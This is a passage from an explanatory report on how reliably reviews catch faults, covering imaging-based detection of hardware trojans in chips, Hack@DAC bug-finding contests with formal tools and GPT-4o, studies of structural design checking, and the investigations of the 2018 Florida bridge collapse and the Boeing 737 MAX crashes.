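Only about 7 percent of the cells that the software flagged had changed. The false alarms would be a serious problem if each took a day to investigate, but a person only has to look at two small pictures. At a minute per flagged cell, someone could check all 554 in about nine hours. Looking at all 3.4 million cells at the same pace would take more than six years without a break.

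The inspector has this advantage because the layout is a trusted reference. Even a trojan that looked like a manufacturing mistake would count as a difference from the layout.

Reviewers also have fewer harmless differences to sort through in a chip than in the xz package. A foundry normally has no reason to add or replace cells, so the false alarms came mainly from the imaging and the software. Dust and debris alone affected 161 cells.

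### Cells that look the same

The 28 nm chip was harder to check, partly because its images were noisier and a single speck of dust could cover a whole row of its cells. Ruhr University Bochum quoted the researcher Steffen Becker as hoping that clean rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would solve the problem.

Dorschel and colleagues, including Becker and Moos, later reanalyzed the same images to find out whether the problem came from the images or from the cells themselves. For each type of cell, they combined up to 50 examples and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed much of the noise. They then compared cells of the same width that perform different operations and scored their similarity by the share of vias that matched, so 12 matches out of 16 gave a score of 0.75.

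The average score was 0.50 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for the older technologies. Five pairs of 28 nm cells had identical via patterns, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm, so better pictures of the same kind would not be enough to tell them apart. In most of these pairs, one cell produces the opposite output from the other. More sensitive imaging that shows differences in the silicon's chemistry might distinguish them, but it would be expensive to use on a whole chip.

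The reanalysis also produced a better way to detect replaced cells. The new method flags a cell when it looks more like another type than the type in the layout, rather than when it looks unusual. Without machine learning, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the blue team had missed. The test was probably not fully blind, since Moos had made the original changes.

False alarms for replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 at 28 nm and from 136 to 30 at 90 nm. But at 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, because the software misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods together because they tend to fail for different reasons.

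The red team chose its changes at random, but a skilled attacker could swap cells for others that look alike, so even finding 24 out of 24 does not show that the method would stop one. Dorschel and colleagues replaced only two or three cells in the layout files for a small processor, and this disabled the protection that keeps ordinary programs out of restricted memory. They did not manufacture the altered chips, but the replacements looked so similar to the originals that inspection with these images would probably miss them.

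Designers can make inspection more reliable by excluding the cells that have look-alikes. An attacker could still insert one of the excluded cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. Excluding nine types of cell from the 28 nm processor increased its area by only 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent, though the increases might be larger for other designs.

### What the comparison cannot find

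The biggest limitation is that inspectors have to assume the approved layout is safe. A match shows only that the foundry made what the designers sent. If the layout already contains a trojan, for example one added by a designer, the chip will still match it, just as independent builds of the compromised xz package would have matched each other.

The blue team also checked only the area of each chip containing standard cells and photographed only the lowest layers, so a change confined to the wiring above might not appear. Changes to the chemical treatment of the silicon can also alter how a circuit behaves without changing its visible shape.

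Inspection also destroys the chip, so buyers can examine only a sample. This matters less if someone altered the layout file or the masks, because every chip made from them would contain the change. But if someone replaced 1 percent of a shipment with altered chips, a random sample of ten would have only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

### Protecting a layout before manufacture

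Designers can also try to make a layout hard to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, Knechtel, Eslami and colleagues (2025) organized a contest to test this using 7 nm technology. Four teams with a total of 23 chip designers looked for weaknesses in representative layouts and tried to fix them. Three experts in chip design and security worked against the teams and kept developing new ways to insert trojans.

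The attackers found some exploitable weaknesses even in highly optimized layouts. Under realistic rules, the defenders had to meet every timing and manufacturing requirement, so they could not protect a chip by making it too slow or impossible to produce. Neither side could use filler or spare cells for easy attacks or defenses.

This task was much harder than the blue team's in Bochum, because the 23 designers had to anticipate every change that someone might make later, rather than find particular changes that already existed. The attackers needed only one change that worked, which helps explain how three people could defeat defenses built by a much larger group.

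Nobody made or photographed the altered chips, so the contest does not show that these trojans would also escape inspection after manufacture. A layout that is easy to tamper with can still be a good reference for detecting the tampering. But 7 nm cells are smaller than any in the Bochum study, and Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become harder to tell apart as they shrink.

### Searching the written design

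A comparison with the layout can't reveal faults that were there from the start, so someone has to find them earlier, usually without a trusted reference. The best evidence on how well people do this comes from Hack@DAC, a competition that began in 2018. Teams receive the written description of a chip and search it for security bugs, many of which the organizers planted.

In *When a Patch is Not Enough*, Dessouky, Gens and colleagues (2018) analyzed the first competition, which had 54 teams. The researchers worked with Intel to model many of the planted bugs on real vulnerabilities. The teams knew the chip's security goals and could use any method. They relied on reading the design and on simulation, running the design on a computer to see how the chip would behave. The final, on a chip called PULPissimo, lasted eight hours.

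The researchers then tried to detect 31 bugs in PULPissimo with commercial tools for *formal verification*, which means checking by mathematical proof whether a design meets a stated requirement. They already knew where each bug was, a large advantage that people verifying a real design don't have. Even so, they could write suitable requirements for only 17 of the bugs, and the tools detected 15.

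| | Found by formal tools | Missed by formal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Found by at least one team | 8 | 11 |
| Missed by every team | 7 | 5 |

The text of the paper contradicts the table of results about a few bugs, so these counts are approximate.

The teams found 19 of the 31 bugs, or 61 percent, but this overstates their detection rate. Ten of the bugs were already in PULPissimo before the competition and are listed largely because participants discovered them. The teams found only 10 of the 21 planted bugs, or 48 percent. That is their combined result, so the average team must have found fewer. However, the teams had only eight hours for the final, and they found real bugs that the organizers had not known about.

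Formal tools and people were good at finding different bugs. The tools detected 7 of the 12 bugs that every team missed and 8 of the 19 that at least one team found. Adding a tool may therefore help more than adding another person. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the people using the tools already knew about the bugs.

For example, no team noticed that the chip checked only 31 of the 32 bits of a password, but a formal tool detected it. The tools missed a bug in which the designer had used a setting that was always on instead of a similarly named one that controlled access. Many teams found that bug because the name suggested a security problem. Both the teams and the tools missed an encryption key in unprotected memory. The key's location depended on software that was not part of the hardware description, so no one could tell from the description alone whether the key was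 safe.

Dessouky and colleagues call bugs *HardFails* if they escape current checks but attackers can exploit them through software. They argue that bugs involving several parts of a chip are especially hard to detect, but the results support this only weakly. Teams found 9 of the 16 bugs that involved more than one part and 10 of the 15 that involved just one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The formal tools did much better on bugs that involved more than one part, finding 12 of 16, compared with 3 of the 15 others.

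Large designs are still difficult for formal tools. When the researchers tried to analyze the whole chip, the software ran out of memory, so they had to choose which parts to include. Someone who did not already know where the bugs were might leave out a part needed to find them.

### AI in hardware competitions

More recent entrants have added AI to these methods. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe how they searched for bugs in OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, at Hack@DAC in 2024 and 2025 and at a related event. They used simulation, formal verification, tools that flag suspicious code, and *fuzzing*, which runs a design on many automatically generated inputs.

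For the AI analysis, GPT-4o received one part of the chip at a time, along with its security rules and a list of common weaknesses. It found a disabled protection against attackers who measure a chip's physical behavior, and a path through which software could read a secret key. Formal verification also found the path to the key. GPT-4o, formal verification and the code checker all found another bug, which could erase secret data at the wrong time.

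Paria and colleagues do not report how many planted bugs they missed or how many of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so a detection rate can't be calculated from their work. GPT-4o is also an old model now. The newer Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on Mahmud's small designs, but many bugs in a complete chip appear only when several parts interact, and an AI given one part at a time may miss them, as a person would.

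The researchers treated everything the AI reported as a suspicion until a simulation, a formal tool or a working test confirmed it. They also had the AI write the requirements for the formal tools to check. This could help with the problem Dessouky and colleagues had in 2018, when they could not write suitable requirements for 14 of the 31 bugs. But an AI-written requirement can be valid code and still specify the wrong property, and proving it would then give no assurance about the one the engineers cared about.

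## Checking structural designs, from planted errors to the Florida bridge collapse

A chip maker can simulate a circuit and test samples before selling it, but most bridges are one of a kind, so engineers have to find errors in the design before anything can be tested at full scale. Safety factors, which make a structure stronger than the expected loads require, allow for variation in loads and materials but not for human error. In *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023) report that many studies attribute 60 to 90 percent of structural failures to human error. They object that investigators often don't ask what led people to make the error or let it through.

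### Three kinds of check

In *Checking Models in Structural Design*, Stewart and Melchers (1989) studied three ways of checking a design. In *self-checking*, designers recheck their own work. In *independent detailed checking*, another engineer works through the calculations. In *overview checking*, an experienced engineer judges whether the results are plausible without repeating every step. The Eurocodes, Europe's standards for structural design, set out a similar scale, from self-checking through normal supervision to checking by a third party. The level depends partly on how reliable the structure has to be.

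An overview check can be very quick. In *Quick Methods Finding Errors in Structural Analysis and Design Results*, Hanson (2006) interviewed 35 engineers at nine firms and compiled ten questions for this kind of check. One is whether the building weighs what the engineer expects, which the engineer can check just by adding up the upward forces at the supports. Another is whether the beams have a normal depth. A steel beam's depth in inches is usually about half its length in feet, so if the software proposes an 8-inch beam for a 40-foot span, something is probably wrong.

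The engineers gave Hanson 87 examples of errors and how they had found them or would find them. The most common method, with 23 examples, was comparing two results, such as a hand calculation and a computer's. In another 22, the engineers relied on experience with earlier projects. In 14 examples, or 16 percent, the problem was discovered only during or after construction. Because the engineers chose which examples to describe, this percentage is not an estimate of the share of all errors missed before construction.

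### Experiments with planted errors

Stewart and Melchers surveyed practicing engineers to study the two kinds of check that involve a second person. In one survey, they planted several errors in wind load calculations for a low-rise frame and had engineers check them. They then examined whether how often engineers caught an error was related to its size, its effect on the design and the time spent checking. To study self-checking, they used undergraduates' reassessments of their own exam answers.

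Earlier researchers had described error detection with a simple formula based on checking time. By this formula, if the first hour of checking finds half of the errors, the second hour finds half of the rest. Stewart and Melchers concluded that the existing models were too simple for their data and proposed others that accounted for the size of the error, the time available and the checker's experience.

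*Checking Models in Structural Design* describes its data as limited and its results as preliminary, so the results are a poor basis for a general detection rate. Students correcting an examination also differ from a designer who has worked on a building for months and may no longer question its basic assumptions. Calculating wind loads on a low frame is routine, so the survey provides little evidence of how well engineers check an unusual structure.

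### Simulating errors and checks

Researchers can't construct unsafe buildings to study design errors, so Stewart and Melchers simulated the design process on a computer. Their program designed a rafter for a steel-framed building in many small steps, such as looking up a number in a table. At each step, it randomly determined whether the designer made an error and, if so, how large. Repeating this many times produced a range of designs, some too weak. The researchers could then add checks to the simulation and see how much safer the rafters became.

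They found that checks were most effective when they caught 60 to 90 percent of errors. Since a check that caught every error would be better, this presumably means that most of the gain in safety comes as the detection rate rises through that range. Two separate checks were often enough to virtually eliminate failures caused by human error. This roughly matches the formula for independent reviewers, by which two such checks would together miss only 1 to 16 percent of errors.

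*Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) gives the assumptions behind a similar simulation, in which a designer designs a concrete beam in 11 steps. The error rates came mostly from surveys. For example, people got a one-step calculation wrong about 1.3 percent of the time and a six-step calculation wrong about 7.7 percent of the time. The simulated designers rechecked their work whenever a result looked unreasonable, and the table shows how many errors this removed.

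| Kind of step | Errors per 1,000 designs before self-correction | After | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 205 | 27 | 87% |
| Reading a chart | 18 | 2 | 88% |
| Looking up a value in a table | 50 | 35 | 30% |
| Choosing steel bars from a ranked list | 12 | 12 | 1% |
| Total | 285 | 76 | 73% |

A misplaced decimal point can make a beam ten times too large, which is easy to notice, but someone who misreads a table often takes a neighboring number, and the result still looks sensible. So the overall figure of 73 percent depends heavily on which errors occur.

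It also depends on the generous assumption that a designer would reject any beam whose depth was more than 50 percent away from the correct one. A real designer doesn't know the correct depth, so the simulation in effect supplied a rough trusted reference. The assumption may be fair for an ordinary beam, since an experienced engineer has seen hundreds of them.

Stewart also assumed that every event was statistically independent of the others. Nessim and Jordaan had already called this assumption restrictive in *Models for Human Error in Structural Reliability* (1985).

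Finally, the beam simulation covers only *slips*, which are unintended errors such as getting a sum wrong. It leaves out *mistakes*, in which the designer deliberately does something that turns out to be wrong. Stewart's example is choosing an unsuitable combination of loads. Repeating the arithmetic will expose a slip, but a checker who shares the designer's mistaken belief will get the same wrong answer.

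In a later simulation, checks removed fewer errors. De Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014), in *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, modeled the design of a concrete beam in an office building. Without checking, 78 percent of the designs were free of error. Self-checking raised this to 85 percent, and a further check by a superior raised it to 89 percent. Self-checking corrected about a third of the faulty designs, and the superior corrected about a quarter of those that remained, both far below 60 percent.

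Even so, the superior's check made structural failure three to five times less likely than self-checking alone, because it removed nearly all the errors that left the beam with far too little steel. An earlier version of the model, in de Haan (2012), *The design of a human reliability assessment method for structural engineering*, estimated the reduction at 2.4 to 4 times. A check can therefore miss most errors and still prevent most collapses if the dangerous errors are easy to spot. De Haan and colleagues warn that their error rates are quite subjective and the results useful only for comparing design processes.

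### How firms review designs now

*State of Internal Design Review Process in Structural Engineering* (2023) is based on interviews with 22 people at 16 US firms. About 70 percent of the firms had a formal, documented review process, and the rest reviewed designs informally. Firms that design buildings typically spent about 5 percent of a project's hours on review. Most of the employees' suggestions were about allowing more time for review or using the time better.

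Five percent may be enough for an overview check of a familiar kind of building, but is unlikely to be enough for another engineer to repeat the whole design. The interviews did not measure how many errors the reviews caught, and according to the study, time and procedure alone don't determine a review's quality.

### The bridge at Florida International University

On March 15, 2018, an unfinished footbridge fell onto an eight-lane road in Miami, killing a construction worker and five people in vehicles. The bridge was meant to connect Florida International University with the neighboring city of Sweetwater. The span was a single concrete truss 174 feet long that weighed about 930 tons, according to *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University* (2019), a report by OSHA, the US workplace safety agency.

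The fullest account is *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The NTSB attributed the collapse to calculation errors by the design firm, FIGG Bridge Engineers, and listed an inadequate independent review as a contributing cause.

A single row of concrete posts and diagonals connected the bridge's walkway to a canopy above it. At the north end, a diagonal called member 11 sloped down to the walkway at about 32 degrees, so it pushed both down and sideways on the joint where they met. The downward push clamped the joint together, while the sideways push tended to slide it off the end of the walkway. Friction and the steel bars crossing the joint had to resist the sliding.

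With the values FIGG chose, the formula for the joint's strength comes down to

strength = 0.9 × (strength of the steel bars + permanent clamping force).

FIGG made errors in calculating both strength and load. It calculated a sideways push of less than 1 million pounds. After the collapse, four engineers at the Federal Highway Administration each built a separate model of the bridge, and all four got about 1.8 million pounds.

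FIGG also overestimated the joint's strength by about 20 percent. Engineers normally multiply a structure's weight by 1.25 to be cautious, because more weight usually makes failure more likely. In the formula for the joint's strength, however, the weight supplies the clamping force, so increasing it makes the joint look stronger. FIGG used 1.25 anyway and also counted temporary loads such as pedestrians as part of the permanent clamping force. The Federal Highway Administration recommends a factor of 0.9 here and considers 1.0 the highest justifiable value.

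The investigators estimated that the joint needed roughly 18 square inches of steel, but FIGG's design provided 4.8. The materials passed their tests and the builder, MCM, had followed the plans closely, so even perfect inspection of the construction work would not have revealed the design error.

FIGG already had evidence that its figure for the sideways push was wrong. Another of its computer models, of the completed bridge, had produced a push of about 2 million pounds at the same joint. FIGG did not use that result to design the joint, and the NTSB could not determine why. The two results differed by a factor of two, and comparing results was the most common way of finding errors that Hanson's interviewees described.

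### What the independent reviewer left out

Florida required an outside firm to review the design because the bridge was an unusual type. Under the state's manual, the reviewer had to verify the design independently, using different software, and not just check the designer's calculations.

FIGG had planned to give this job to another of its own offices until the Florida Department of Transportation objected. The engineering firm Louis Berger then offered to do it for $110,000, while two competitors bid $85,000 and $63,000. Louis Berger soon agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks instead of ten.

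Its engineer built a new computer model of the bridge, as the state's manual required, but modeled only the finished structure. He did not analyze the joints or the stages of construction, when the forces were different. He told investigators that he had suggested analyzing the joints but that FIGG had not agreed to the necessary time and money. He also said the construction stages were outside the job's scope, although the NTSB points to design rules in the contract that covered them. The manual did not specifically require a reviewer to check every joint.

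Leaving out the joints was probably the more serious omission. According to the NTSB's analysis, the joint that failed would have faced its largest sideways push in the completed bridge, which Louis Berger did model. The firm's engineer had calculated the forces in the members, so working out how hard member 11 pushed on the joint might have exposed the problem.

Louis Berger nevertheless certified that it had verified the plans and that they met state and federal requirements. Nothing in the certificate indicated that the review had left out the joints.

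Louis Berger was also not qualified for the job. In 2013 the state had rejected its application to work on complex concrete bridges because its engineers had not documented enough experience. A technical error caused the state's website to list the firm as qualified, and Louis Berger referred FIGG to that listing.

Adding reviewers helps little if none of them does the calculation that contains the error. Thirty-seven people from the university, the state, the county, the federal government and their consultants also reviewed the plans. But the state described its review as high-level and checked no calculations, noting that the project required an independent review for that purpose.

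In June 2016, 21 months before the collapse, the state's engineers told FIGG to pay particular attention to sliding forces at the joints during every stage of tensioning the steel. FIGG replied that the final design would verify the stresses at each step, and the state did not check whether it did. The engineers had noticed the right problem, but it went unfixed, as did many of the concerns that reviewers raised in OpenSSL and PHP.

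### Nineteen days of cracks

Warning signs then appeared in the bridge itself. On February 24, 2018, as workers removed the temporary supports at the casting yard, they heard a loud crack and found that the concrete had split at the joint. On March 10 a crew moved the span into place over the road and slackened steel rods inside member 11 that were needed only for the move. The cracks grew much larger, and some were eventually more than half an inch wide, 40 times the width engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete.

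Several people raised the alarm, at least mildly:

- On March 12, MCM sent FIGG photographs and wrote that some of the cracks were rather large and of concern. FIGG answered the next morning that it did not see a safety issue.
- On March 13, the inspection firm Bolton, Perez recommended monitoring the cracks and asked for the results of FIGG's analysis.
- On March 14, the company that was to tighten the rods again said that FIGG should analyze the bridge before anyone did more work. MCM replied that FIGG had already confirmed there was no safety issue.

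FIGG's remedy was to retighten the rods in member 11. This could not return the cracked concrete to its original condition, though it seemed sensible because the cracks had grown after the crew loosened the rods. Because of the diagonal's slope, retightening also added about 1.6 pounds of sideways push for every pound of clamping force. FIGG's lead engineer did not consider the work a change to the design, so no independent engineer reviewed it.

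On the morning of March 15, that engineer looked at the cracks in person and then told a meeting of all the main parties that they posed no safety concern. According to Bolton, Perez's minutes, he also said the cracks looked more significant in person than in the photographs. FIGG's minutes do not include that remark.

Bolton, Perez learned at the meeting that the retightening was about to start. It asked for a written plan but received only a verbal description. FIGG had said the work should stop if the cracks grew, and a Bolton, Perez employee on the bridge watched them and saw no change. The bridge collapsed just after the crew finished tightening, while traffic was waiting at a red light underneath.

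### Why nobody closed the road

The road stayed open even though several parties had the authority to close it or stop work. The state could close it at any time, and had closed it completely for the move five days earlier. Florida's rules also allowed FIGG's lead engineer to direct a closure. The university could suspend the work, and Bolton, Perez had much the same powers as a state engineer, although it was supposed to consult the university and the state. The NTSB blamed all of them, along with MCM, for failing to stop work and close the road. OSHA's investigators also concluded that the engineers should have closed the road, according to WLRN's *Street Should Have Closed before FIU Bridge Collapse, Feds Say* (2019).

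The more likely reason is that everyone relied on FIGG's opinion of its own design. The other parties could see the cracks, but deciding whether they were dangerous required calculations that only FIGG had done. FIGG had already concluded that the joint was strong enough, so it looked for a less serious explanation for the cracks. The other parties may also have taken each repeated assurance as further confirmation, although every assurance came from the same firm.

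The two sets of minutes suggest how easily it can become unclear who is responsible in this situation. Bolton, Perez recorded that FIGG had assured the meeting that the span was safe, while FIGG recorded that "no one expressed concern with safety of the span."

### Comparing the collapse with the simulations

A single collapse, like Heartbleed or xz, can't show how often checks succeed, but it is useful for testing the simulations' assumptions. FIGG's use of 1.25 was a mistake in Stewart's sense rather than a slip, because the firm chose the wrong factor, much as the designer in Stewart's example selects unsuitable loads. Its figure for the sideways push also came from choosing results from the wrong model. Self-checking the arithmetic would not have revealed either error.

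The design also didn't look unreasonable enough to stop anyone. The simulated designers had a good idea of what a correct beam looks like, but Florida's engineers had classified this bridge as a new type, so an overview checker would have had few similar bridges to compare it with.

The reviews were not independent either. The state skipped the calculations because it expected Louis Berger to verify them, and Louis Berger skipped the joints because FIGG would not pay for them. Suppose two reviewers each catch 75 percent of the errors in the parts they examine but skip the same fifth of the design. Each then catches 60 percent of all errors, the bottom of Stewart and Melchers's range. If they missed errors independently, together they would miss 16 percent. Because they skip the same part, they miss 25 percent, and adding more reviewers who also skip it can't bring the figure below 20 percent.

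In Stewart's simulation, designers who noticed a suspicious result kept reworking it until they were confident in it. In Florida, people noticed the cracks, but the work continued. De Haan and colleagues' simulation is more realistic on this point because it lets a design proceed with the wrong value after two failed attempts to correct it.

The NTSB recommended that independent reviews of bridges cover the joints and the stages of construction. This should help prevent gaps like the one in Louis Berger's review. It would not help much if a designer could still negotiate the reviewer's fee down by almost half without anyone asking which parts of the review would be cut.

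## The safety review of the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went through a much larger review than the Florida bridge. Recalculating the forces on the joint could have revealed the bridge's error, but the flight-control function involved in the MAX's two crashes behaved as its engineers had designed it to. The crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed all 346 people on board.

### What MCAS did

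The 737 MAX updates an older aircraft, the 737 NG, with larger engines mounted higher and farther forward. The engines tended to push the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This made the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down.

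The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how MCAS automatically moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the aircraft's nose down. It acted when pilots were flying manually with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack passed a threshold. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

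The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the aircraft in 2017, reported that each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position (FAA, 2020). Several commands could therefore move the stabilizer too far for the pilots to counter by pulling on the column.

On Lion Air flight 610, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had noticed. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each push, but they only partly countered the last few.

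On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor read 59 degrees higher than the right. After MCAS had activated twice, the crew apparently used the switches that disconnect the stabilizer's motor. But the stabilizer was still pushing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the column. Flight data suggest that they reconnected the motor about half a minute before impact, and that MCAS then activated once more.

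### Four seconds to respond

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In a *functional hazard assessment*, engineers rate the consequences of each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the rating determines how much protection the design needs. Boeing rated a mistaken activation in normal flight as major, meaning it might reduce control of the aircraft or increase the crew's workload.

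The rating relied on pilots recognizing the problem easily and correcting it at once. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, explains the arithmetic. Boeing allowed one second for pilots to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move

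0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which pilots should have been able to overcome. The first activations on the two fatal flights lasted about ten and nine seconds. At the same rate, the stabilizer would have moved about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees.

The four-second response time came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect and how to respond. The three-second reaction time appears in guidance from 1968, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported it. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected the problem. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes a ten-second test scenario that a Boeing test pilot flew with a "catastrophic" result.

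Boeing checked its rating in a simulator, but the tests moved the stabilizer directly and did not include a faulty sensor. On the real flights, a false sensor reading made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The airline crews therefore had to work out which of several warnings to deal with first, instead of recognizing a single problem as the simulator pilots did.

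Boeing's engineers had considered the possibility that the MCAS flight-control software would activate repeatedly. They dismissed the danger because they assumed the crew would return the stabilizer to a safe position after each activation, so several would be no worse than one.

Another analysis examined combined failures, but for the sensors it covered only the worst case, in which one gave no reading and the other gave a false one. Boeing already considered this case catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The analysis therefore left out the much more likely case of one false reading. If each sensor failed independently on one flight in 100,000, both would fail together on one flight in 10 billion, but at least one would fail on about one flight in 50,000.

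### A change made after the assessment

Boeing originally designed MCAS for high speeds. In March 2016, during development, it decided to extend MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behavior near a stall. Control surfaces are less effective at low speed, so MCAS had to move the stabilizer farther to have the same effect. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, said MCAS had evolved from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive".

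Revision C of the software requirements covered only high speeds, and Boeing had analyzed combined failures for that revision. Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had judged high speed to be the critical case and decided the safety analysis did not need revising.

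The NTSB reports, however, that pilots re-evaluated the hazards in a simulator after the 2016 change and that the ratings stayed the same. Both accounts can be true if nobody added this evaluation to the formal safety analysis, in which case a later reviewer would have had no record of it to check.

Boeing also left the low-speed function out of its certification plans and preliminary safety assessment, so anyone who relied on those documents was reviewing a more limited function than the one on the aircraft. Around the time of Revision D, Boeing removed MCAS from the draft of the pilots' operating manual without a formal process to make sure that specialists in every relevant field agreed.

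### What the regulator saw

Because the MAX was an update, FAA rules allowed the review to focus on what had changed and what those changes affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were unchanged and MCAS did not affect them, so they received no new scrutiny, even though MCAS had changed what a false reading from them could do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that reviews also cover the parts that affect a change. Reviewers of Chromium OS had a similar difficulty when the danger depended on code outside the files they were reading.

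Some people at the FAA knew about MCAS, but they received the information in fragments and worked in separate groups. Many certification documents were revisions of 737 NG documents, and the description of MCAS was spread across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The board responsible for pilot training did not fully know what MCAS did. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, even Boeing's chief engineer for the MAX approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

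The FAA asked whether the many small differences from the older aircraft might together require more pilot training. Boeing replied that there was no precedent for considering their combined effect and that FAA guidance did not require it. The FAA accepted this answer in January 2016.

The FAA had also delegated much of the review to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. It initially let them approve about 40 percent of the certification plans and later delegated more, including safety documents related to MCAS. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees. The FAA office overseeing them had 45 people, including 24 engineers, for all of Boeing's aircraft programs.

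Delegation is common around the world, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider it unsafe in itself. But it believed more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design, because specialists who knew the details would have asked for a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer. That seems plausible, but the three-second reaction time came from the FAA's own guidance, so FAA engineers might not have questioned it.

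### Pressure on reviewers

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The FAA's oversight office had already interviewed these employees and identified the same problem. Boeing's procedures required them to try to resolve difficulties internally first. They could contact FAA engineers directly only to understand an accepted way of meeting a rule, and then had to submit a summary of the conversation to their own organization.

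Boeing also had a commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor change. The House report describes pressure to keep up production, a plan to downplay MCAS, and a goal of limiting extra pilot training to what a computer-based course could provide. A reviewer who called MCAS a major new function might have put that goal at risk.

The effect of pressure is harder to establish than the other causes. The Joint Authorities Technical Review does not identify a reviewer who doubted that MCAS was safe and approved it anyway. A reviewer who believed the four-second assumption could have approved it without pressure.

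### Who was to blame

The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee also found a "culture of concealment".

The Joint Authorities Technical Review puts more emphasis on procedures, communication and staffing than the NTSB report, which concentrates on Boeing's assumptions about pilots and the FAA guidance that allowed those assumptions. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the report did not analyze the pilots' actions.

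Boeing put more emphasis on the pilots' role in the crashes. Koenig and Krisher, in *Safety board*, reported its position that the crews should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow an existing procedure. The Indonesian accident report also points to maintenance, because the faulty sensor came from a repair. The FAA treats airline maintenance and pilot training as possible contributing factors, separate from the aircraft's design.

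Some evidence supports Boeing's position. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same sensor fault, disconnected the stabilizer motor and flew safely to their destination. But they disconnected it only after the MCAS software had activated several times, and the NTSB concluded that the crews on this flight and the two that crashed did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also disconnected the motor, but they could then correct the stabilizer only by turning a wheel by hand, which becomes harder as speed increases.

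The accounts also differ on whether the original review followed the rules. Boeing and the FAA have suggested that it did, and the House committee replied that if two compliant aircraft can crash within five months, the rules are inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review agreed that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules for treating the MAX as an update, but found that Boeing had not assessed MCAS against a rule requiring cockpit systems to suit the pilots who use them.

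### Whether closer reading of the code would have helped

The original review failed in four ways: Boeing made a wrong assumption about pilots, changed MCAS after assessing it, divided the review among people who each saw only part of the system, and pressured some of them. Closer reading of the code would have helped most with the late change to MCAS. A reviewer who compared Revision D with Revision C would have seen the new low-speed values and could have asked for a new safety analysis. This would mainly have helped the FAA, since Boeing already knew about the change.

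Closer reading of the code would have done much less to correct the wrong assumption about how pilots would react. A reader might have noticed that MCAS relied on a single sensor, much as OpenSSL relied on the length stated in a message. But whether a mistaken activation was dangerous depended on the pilots' reactions, which a reader could not have determined from the code. Closer reading also would not have given the separate groups a view of the whole system or made it easier for reviewers under pressure to object.

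An early evaluation of Boeing's redesigned software shows the limits of checking a program against its requirements. In May 2019, the Technical Advisory Board (2020), an independent panel set up by the FAA, examined the records for this software. The panel was highly confident that the program did what its requirements specified, but it had assumed that those requirements were complete. Further safety analysis led Boeing to change the requirements, adding more cross-checks and backups.

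One fault was easier to find, because comparing the software with the intended design could have revealed it. An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed was supposed to work on every MAX, but it worked only if the airline had chosen an optional display. The alert could have helped Lion Air's mechanics find the faulty sensor after the flight before the crash. During the two crash flights, it might not have saved the planes, because the crews already faced several warnings.

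### The review before the aircraft's return

After the first crash, the FAA ordered pilots to follow a revised emergency procedure while work on a permanent fix continued. Safety still depended on how pilots responded, and the second crash happened four months later. Regulators then grounded the MAX worldwide.

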